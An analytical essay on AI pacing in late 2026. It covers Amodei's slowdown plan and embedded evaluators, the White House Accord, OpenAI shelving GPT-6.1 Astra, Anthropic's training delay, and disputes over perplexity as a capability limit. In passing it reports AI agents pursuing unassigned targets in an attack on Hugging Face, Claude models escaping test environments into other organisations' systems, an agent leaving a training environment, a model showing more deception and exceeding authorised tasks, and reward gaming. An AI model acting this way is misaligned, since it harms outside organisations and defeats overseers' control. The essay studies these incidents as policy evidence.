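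Musk's reply was the most surprising. He had signed the pause letter in 2023, but his own company was absent from the July statement. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, rents a great deal of data-centre capacity from Musk. It is hard to tell which way this influenced him. He had a reason to stay on good terms with a large customer, but a customer that slows down may also need less computing power.

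### The three steps in Amodei's essay

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. July's attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents pursued targets nobody had given them, also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier developer to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

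His plan had three steps, which the companies and governments did not need to take strictly in order.

Each frontier developer would admit a team of embedded outside evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as one candidate. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

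Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball considered this the essay's most telling admission (*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Evaluators inside the company could look for what it had left out. They would also make a joint slowdown easier to sustain, since rivals could ask them, rather than Anthropic, whether Anthropic was complying.

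**Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".

**Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei thought the easiest agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A requirement that every country test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

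When the essay was published, only its first step was binding, and only on Anthropic. The company committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wanted governments to make the others do the same. The second and third steps were requests to companies and governments that had not agreed to them. Amodei's approach resembles Osgood's graduated reciprocation, except that he also asked for a law in case nobody matched his concession.

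### Talks that began before the essay

On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). So the three companies were already cooperating before the essay appeared, and probably before Coxon resigned. Altman's remarks to his staff and to Fortune also came before the essay. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence that Amodei changed his rivals' minds, and he may have written the essay knowing roughly how two of them would respond.

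It could still have made a difference by making their agreement public. Earlier that week, Altman had been unsure whether the other developers would join a slowdown. By Saturday evening, four of them had publicly said they supported one. Such news helps in an assurance game, where each player is willing to cooperate if it expects the others to. Musk's post was probably the most informative, since Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among the companies in the talks.

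However, none of the endorsements required the leaders to give anything up, and the leaders had not agreed on what they were endorsing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in mid-November that "no one knows what that means" when people call for pacing. He thought the vagueness let opponents attack proposals nobody had made and let supporters claim benefits that no real policy would deliver. An executive could also support pacing in general and later reject every specific proposal.

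Of everything OpenAI did that month, Altman's promise about evaluators is the most likely to have come from the essay. Within hours, he called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. He was committing to a specific step, and he credited the idea to Amodei. The companies might have discussed evaluators privately beforehand, but neither Altman nor Lehane has said so.

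### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's shelved model

On the five-step scale of responses, Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators was a specific promise. It would become a verifiable action once evaluators were at work and free to publish what they found. The main risk to Anthropic is embarrassment, because evaluators may report incidents that the company would rather handle quietly. Admitting evaluators does not by itself slow development. Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model only at the end of November, after it had sold shares to the public.

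OpenAI gave up more in September, although it had not made the original appeal. Altman told Fortune that the company would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He later said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Postponing the listing probably had drawbacks for OpenAI, since going public would have let it raise money from the public and made it easier for investors and staff to sell their shares. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would pay for a lot of research. The postponement kept some shareholder pressure off OpenAI's safety decisions but did not slow the research. Altman also gave the interview the day before Amodei published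 his essay, so the essay cannot have prompted the decision unless Altman had seen it in advance.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

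OpenAI made a sacrifice by giving up the planned launch of a leading product. The decision only partly fits Amodei's idea of pacing, because OpenAI applied its own standards to its own tests instead of relying on outside evaluators. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had not released the model but couldn't tell how bad it was.

The tests probably influenced the decision more than Amodei did. Jain referred to the company's standards, not to the essay. After July, OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to sell a model that deceived people and exceeded its instructions, since another attack on an outside company could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits. The essay and the three endorsements may have made the decision easier by reducing the fear that rivals would exploit it, but nobody at OpenAI has said so publicly.

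OpenAI did not slow down everywhere. On 29 September it presented new products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent, including a personal assistant. In mid-November it released a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A single delay of about a month is too short to show a sustained change, but the shelving of GPT-6.1 will look like the start of one if OpenAI continues to hold back models that fail its tests when a competitor is gaining on it.

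### The White House Accord

On the same day as OpenAI's product launch, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

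1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

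The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord created no legal duties, although its text left room for Congress or regulators to adopt the measures later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The external auditor only slightly resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator. An auditor could satisfy the accord by visiting once a year to review the company's procedures, whereas an embedded evaluator would be present while the company trained its models. The accord sets a common safety standard but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still develop it as fast as before.

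At first the accord had no dates either. Trump considered appointing a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In mid-October the administration's AI task force adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on these deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

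| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring those controls up to a basic internal standard | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

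The deadlines make the promises easier to check, because in January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But the companies set no date for finishing an audit. The White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meetings, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All of the commitments remain voluntary, and the companies face no stated penalty for missing a date.

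### How far Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta went

Google DeepMind supported the essay through Hassabis, joined the talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, and came under the accord when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed it. None of these steps required it to delay a model. SpaceXAI responded similarly. Musk endorsed the essay and signed the accord.

At Meta, Zuckerberg had argued in August against delaying American models by even a month. He could sign the accord without contradicting himself because it left out the delay in Amodei's plan. At the White House, he said that the companies had agreed to build "robust internal controls".

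| Company | Response by the end of October | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Committed to embedded evaluators; signed the accord | Specific promise |
| OpenAI | Promised evaluators too; postponed its listing; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; signed the accord | Costly action |
| Google DeepMind | Endorsed the essay; joined the talks; covered by Google's signature on the accord | Endorsement and part of a specific promise |
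| SpaceXAI | Endorsed the essay; signed the accord | Endorsement and part of a specific promise |
| Meta | Signed the accord | Part of a specific promise |

The accord counts as only partly a specific promise because in October it still had no deadlines and let each company choose who would judge its conduct. By this standard, only OpenAI had clearly done more than make promises by the end of October, and it made at least one of its two sacrifices before the appeal.

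### Incidents, an election and threatened laws

The July attack contributed to both Amodei's essay and the companies' later actions, so some of those actions might have followed without the essay. Amodei gave the attack as a reason for writing, and it made OpenAI's leaders more cautious. Besides that attack, Anthropic reported four occasions on which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident. The accord's wording about hacking closely follows these disclosures.

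The companies also faced political pressure. Amodei published his essay 52 days before the midterm elections. Members of Congress were urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. The companies' own warnings had been in the news for days by then, so the poll may partly reflect the essay's effect on the public.

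The threat of a law explains the accord better than it explains OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Signing let the companies show voters and legislators that they were acting, without giving up much, and let Trump avoid new regulation, which he had resisted. Withholding the model was a much bigger sacrifice to make the same impression. If OpenAI had only wanted to please Congress, it could have stopped at the promise of evaluators.

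The election is also a poor explanation for what came later. The companies agreed on the accord's deadlines a month after the 3 November vote, and Anthropic announced its training delay in the same period. Companies trying only to impress voters would have had less reason to continue, although they still had future legislation to worry about.

### Sacks's dare and the suspicion of regulatory capture

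David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suspected the companies' motives from the start. Late on 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Regulatory capture is when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic.

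Anthropic did ask for rules that might help it. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, and a developer that gives away its weights cannot fix a fault after release. But the power to block the most advanced models would threaten the companies that build them, including Anthropic, so proposing it would be a risk for a company trying to capture its regulator.

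Sacks's dare is harder to answer than his theory of motives. He addressed two leading companies together, so the usual reply, that a company that slows down alone falls behind, is less convincing. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety. By that standard, the two companies could have announced a joint limit in September. They did not, but both promised to admit evaluators and OpenAI withheld a model, though no law required either step.

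Sacks had dared the companies to slow down. On 29 September, he praised them for "accepting responsibility" by signing the accord, even though it contains no commitment to slow down.

### Would a slowdown let China overtake?

Some opponents, including Sacks, warned that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones held back. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt, and China had already dismissed the American talk of pacing as a "Cold War tactic". Amodei had made the same argument himself in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from earlier in 2026, where he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how to persuade them to stop.

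By September he had turned this from a reason not to slow down into a limit on how much to slow down. He wrote that companies in democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allowed, because slowing any further would let those projects pull ahead and endanger national security.

However American developers arrange a slowdown, they cannot gain more time for safety work than the length of their lead before Chinese developers catch up. Suppose the Americans are six months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans slow to three-quarters of that speed and the Chinese do not slow down, the lead shrinks by three months a year and disappears after two years. The Americans make 18 months' worth of progress in those two years, so they gain six months for safety work. If they stop completely instead, the lead disappears after six months,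 and they gain the same six months.

Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. If the American lead is shorter than that, democracies cannot gain that time on their own without falling behind, and his plan depends on its hardest step, an agreement with China. A somewhat shorter lead would be enough if Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, because slowing the frontier would slow them too.

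Anthropic also wanted to stop the sale of the most advanced chips to China. This could lengthen the lead and allow a longer slowdown, but it could also make the agreement with China harder to reach, because Chinese officials who already see pacing as a tactic would be asked to cooperate with the country that was trying to hold them back. Amodei answered that a shared speed limit would require little sacrifice, since going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. Each side would still need to check that the other was complying, which he acknowledged would be difficult.

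The China objection is therefore a serious argument against a long slowdown by American companies alone, but it has little bearing on the plan's embedded evaluators, who can work inside a company without delaying it.

### Karpf's objection to companies setting their own pace

Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere, but thought it a mistake to let the AI industry design its own oversight. He directed much of his criticism at embedded evaluators, the step that Amodei had made binding on Anthropic. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that the government requires those supervisors, and that banks listen to them because they fear heavy fines. He thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001.

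Karpf also doubted that evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and its competitors offered top engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Karpf argued that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk will eventually apply to join them, and that the money to match those salaries would probably come from people with a stake in the company. He quoted the blogger SE Gyges's view that METR has too few staff and is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

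Amodei would agree with the part of this objection that concerns the lack of a law. He had asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and he repeated the request in his November proposals for legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses. But Karpf's alternative was also unavailable in September. He cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer-protection and competition agency), who had said that the agency could do far more with its existing powers, but the administration chose self-policing. Companies that waited for the government to impose evaluators would probably have had none.

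Evaluators without legal power can still be useful if their contracts prevent the company from vetoing or delaying what they publish. A company that expelled its evaluators would alert its rivals and the public, and a report of a secret training run could end a pacing agreement even without a fine. Developers could reduce evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they assess by paying them from a common fund and barring them from working for a company they had recently assessed.

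It is harder to answer Karpf's observation that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. OpenAI postponed its own listing, citing safety, so Anthropic could have done the same. Amodei could reply that a listing raises money for safety research as well as for competing, and that Anthropic needs to stay at the frontier to influence anyone. A rival deciding whether to trust his appeal would still notice that Anthropic had asked the industry for restraint while keeping to its own commercial timetable.

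## Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's proposed limits and the letter asking them to trust each other

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading that month, was delaying training of its next model. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their AI becomes. Four days earlier, a former Anthropic researcher had warned his old colleagues that their distrust of rivals could prevent this kind of agreement.

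### How the Race to the Top works

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described the Race to the Top as using "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices. Anthropic adopts a practice that draws some researchers to the company and may also win favour with customers and journalists. Competitors see what they are losing and copy the practice. Amodei compared this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thought people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

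Suppose that Alder, in the earlier invented example, gives outside testers early access to its models, and five researchers a year turn down Birch because it doesn't. If replacing each researcher costs Birch $2 million, it loses $10 million a year. Copying the practice for $6 million would save it $4 million, even if Birch did not trust Alder or care about safety. But Birch would not hold back a model to keep the same five researchers if the delay cost $500 million. The Race to the Top therefore works best for cheap practices that job candidates can see, and much less well for getting developers to slow down.

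Amodei's main evidence is that rivals become more interested in a practice once job candidates cite it when turning them down. He did not name the practices or the rivals, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz liked the effect but worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance. The spread of safety frameworks before the Seoul summit is firmer evidence, although governments contributed to it. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique of the company, still says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

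One drawback of the strategy, which Amodei admits, is that a company that leads the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the gain in safety doesn't justify the added speed. He also noted that Amodei concedes the strategy still works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

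### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes the main measures:

- **Later training.** Anthropic moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.
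- **A waiting period.** For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days at first.
- **Staff moves.** Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work indefinitely. It is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build and run its models.
- **Restricted use.** The company paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It also limited its own staff's use of one model until it had done more tests.

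These actions require sacrifices, and the staff moves may be the hardest to reverse. A hundred people is only about 2% of the Anthropic employees listed on LinkedIn in July, but the group includes several senior leaders and comes from the teams Anthropic needs most in a race. The embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September have also started work, so outsiders now have some way to check what the company does.

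Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). In September, AI companies' shares had fallen after Amodei called for a slowdown. The rise does not prove that the delay did Anthropic no harm, because other news may have contributed to it. Over the preceding weekend, rumours that Anthropic has not confirmed had spread that it had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption.

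It is also unclear what prompted the delay. Amodei said that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He had a reason to go first, because he had asked the whole industry to slow down. But he was under pressure from critics who once supported the company. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

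### Is six weeks a long delay?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the passage in full. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it by pausing for six weeks.

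The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, reached a very different figure. Lifland wrote that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. He and his colleagues used their model of when AI could take over AI research and, later, nearly all white-collar work. They assumed that Anthropic's other research would continue during the six weeks.

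That assumption explains most of the difference. Researchers can keep improving their methods without the new model, then use the better methods when they train it in January. They mainly lose the help the new model would have given them in the meantime. If that help would have made research 7% faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days would set research back by about three days.

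The forecasters expect much more from waiting periods, which apply to each new model and so have a cumulative effect:

| Measure | Assumption | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | It lasts throughout AI's rapid self-improvement | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
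| 60- to 90-day waiting period | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |

Lifland stressed that the results for the longest waiting period are highly uncertain. The estimate for the 14-day period also assumes that Anthropic keeps using it, although the company has adopted it only as an experiment.

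Amodei and Lifland are partly measuring different things. Anthropic's customers may have to wait several extra weeks for its next model even if the most dangerous systems arrive almost on schedule. They also disagree about how much time Anthropic can recover. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, while the forecasters' result implies that Anthropic would recover nearly all of it this way. Evaluators inside the company could help settle this by comparing its progress with its earlier plans.

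Some readers of the LessWrong post doubted that Anthropic had slowed down. One suggested that it might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the time on their next stage of training. A chart that Anthropic published four days later makes this more plausible. It included unreleased models from August, September and November, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) noted that the November model scored far above Fable 5.2, the company's best model on the market. Anthropic therefore had a stronger model to work on while it postponed the next one. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause, and that the lost trust would hurt Anthropic more than six weeks of research would help it.

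### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would apply to every frontier developer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented limits on AI as part of OpenAI's purpose, which they described as increasing people's power over their own lives. They argued that even perfectly aligned AI might need limits, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

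*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out OpenAI's two principles. Developers would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor the models.

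Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. They supported this cooperative appeal with evidence of a sacrifice, saying that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent got out of a training environment. The pause shows that OpenAI will stop after an accident, but not that it would stop at an agreed limit when nothing had gone wrong.

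They argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that did not. Those omissions matter more than the principles. Leicht had observed earlier that month that it is easy to support pacing and much harder to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for it. OpenAI did at least suggest something to measure.

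### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The better it predicts the real text, the lower its perplexity.

Suppose a passage has three fragments, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its reciprocal is 64. Because there are three fragments, the model's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A better model that gives each correct fragment a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

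Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In the example, the loss falls from about 1.39 to 0.69. OpenAI's real figures have changed less. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that the models gave to the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

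OpenAI measures perplexity on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data so that models cannot memorise it. Pachocki published the results on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed perplexity as a shared measure. He argued that the methods developers use to build AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large amount of text, and that perplexity tracks progress in this directly.

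It also has practical advantages. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many tests of particular skills become useless once models score nearly full marks, but loss has remained a useful measure. A limit on computing power would miss improvements in how efficiently companies use it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, often far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate the amount.

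Pachocki's figures also showed how quickly OpenAI was improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would take more than ten years at the earlier rate and about 18 months at the later one.

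Pachocki acknowledged that competitors could use the figures to learn where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify sharing them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked him and added, "More than Anthropic did!" In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thanked OpenAI for making a real sacrifice. Pachocki had made a limited concession without waiting for a deal, as in Osgood's graduated reciprocation.

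### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic matched the concession twelve days later, on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude model in 2023. He said he was responding in kind and was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

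**Loss misses later training.** It measures a model after pretraining, so it does not capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

| OpenAI model | Loss (approximate) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
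| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement between developers not to let loss fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

**Companies could manipulate the loss.** A developer could change how it trains or tests a model so that the loss looks worse without making the model less capable. The developer could then stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing.

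**Limiting only pretraining could encourage riskier training.** Companies would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thought could be more dangerous because a model may learn to get rewards in ways its developers did not intend. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

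Kaplan proposed tracking three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He also suggested combining these measures with Amodei's waiting period and with evaluators inside the companies.

His figures are strong evidence against relying on loss alone. However, Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", as Kaplan noted. A rule requiring developers to stop at either a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3 while allowing GPT-4o and o1. Kaplan's objections are therefore mostly reasons to improve the proposal, and he presented them that way.

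A harder problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own code. A loss of 0.8 at one company doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at the other, so outsiders can compare only how fast each company's loss is falling. An outside evaluator could instead test every model on a text that no developer had seen. The evaluator would need access to the companies' unreleased models, which the lapsed testing contract between OpenAI and Anthropic would not have provided.

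### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning and later led a research infrastructure team. He resigned about three months before he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) on 26 November. The letter appeals to Anthropic's staff on the basis of the company's mission. It begins with the belief on which he thinks Anthropic was founded, that the world is better off if the people who develop advanced AI understand its dangers and will make sacrifices to avoid them.

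He thinks this belief can lead careful people to undermine cooperation. His argument has three steps:

1. People who believe their company is the most careful have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so they find it easier to justify compromises on safety.
2. They justify staying ahead partly by saying that they cannot trust anyone else to lead. The better they think of their rivals, the harder this is to defend, so they have an incentive to go on distrusting them.
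3. An agreement to slow down requires trust, because even with outside evaluators the companies will face ambiguities and have to make judgement calls. A company that distrusts its rivals and feels bound to stay ahead will find good reasons to reject every proposal, and may miss its chance to cooperate.

Zarkesh called OpenAI's publication of its losses "a true olive branch", because the company gave up closely guarded information with no assurance that others would do the same. He acknowledged that OpenAI might favour perplexity because a limit based on it would suit the company. In a version updated on 1 December, he also gave Anthropic a great deal of credit for its training delay, staff moves and embedded evaluators.

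### Does a careful company feel bound to lead?

Anthropic's history partly supports the first step. Zarkesh recalled that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Amodei thinks the Race to the Top works best from the front, which gives the company another reason to lead.

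The November delay shows that this pressure has limits. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz thought the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes does not.

The belief can also be reasonable. RogerDearnaley, a reader of the LessWrong post, gave an example in which AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the careful company develops it quickly, and only a 60% chance if anyone else does. In that case, the careful company would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. Anthropic's defenders can also argue that a successful company has more influence over policy, another point CA23 listed in the company's favour.

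But this reasoning supports leading only if the alternative is for someone else to race. Suppose Alder accepts those figures and thinks the chance of a good outcome would rise to 90% if it and Birch both slowed down. If Alder slows down and Birch breaks the agreement, Birch takes the lead and the chance is 60%. Alder should then agree if it is more than 67% sure that Birch will keep its word. If Alder instead thinks the chance of a good outcome with Birch in the lead is 75%, it needs to be only 33% sure, although it still considers itself the safer leader. Underestimating how careful a rival is therefore makes agreement much harder, even for a company that only wants a good outcome.

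CA23 described Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to do alignment research, but argued that the lead would probably be less than a month. If so, staying ahead would give Anthropic little time for safety work, and an agreement with rivals could give it far more.

Other companies can reason in the same way. In its charter, OpenAI made a similar case for staying at the cutting edge. If every developer races because it believes it is the most careful, at most one of them is right. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has made the race worse by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

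### Does Anthropic treat rivals' safety measures as tactics?

Zarkesh's second step is harder to check because it concerns what people privately believe. He based it partly on his own experience, writing that he had not seen the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he left and had hundreds of conversations with people, including staff at other developers. His account is valuable because few people leave Anthropic, but it is one person's account, and someone who has resigned may also have a motive to believe that leaving was right.

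Anthropic's staff have good reasons to distrust OpenAI that don't depend on protecting their own self-image. OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement and omitted its promise to assist a safer rival from its new principles. In February Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines on military use, then signed a contract with the Pentagon within days. OpenAI's staff could list similar reasons to distrust Anthropic, starting with its abandoned commitment to pause.

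A past breach of trust is a reason to ask for verification, but it does not show that every later safety measure is a trick. Publishing the losses gave competitors useful information, whatever OpenAI's motives were. At least one of Anthropic's leaders seems to have understood this, since Kaplan praised the disclosure in his reply and matched it. That counts against the strongest version of Zarkesh's second step.

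### Could distrust prevent an agreement?

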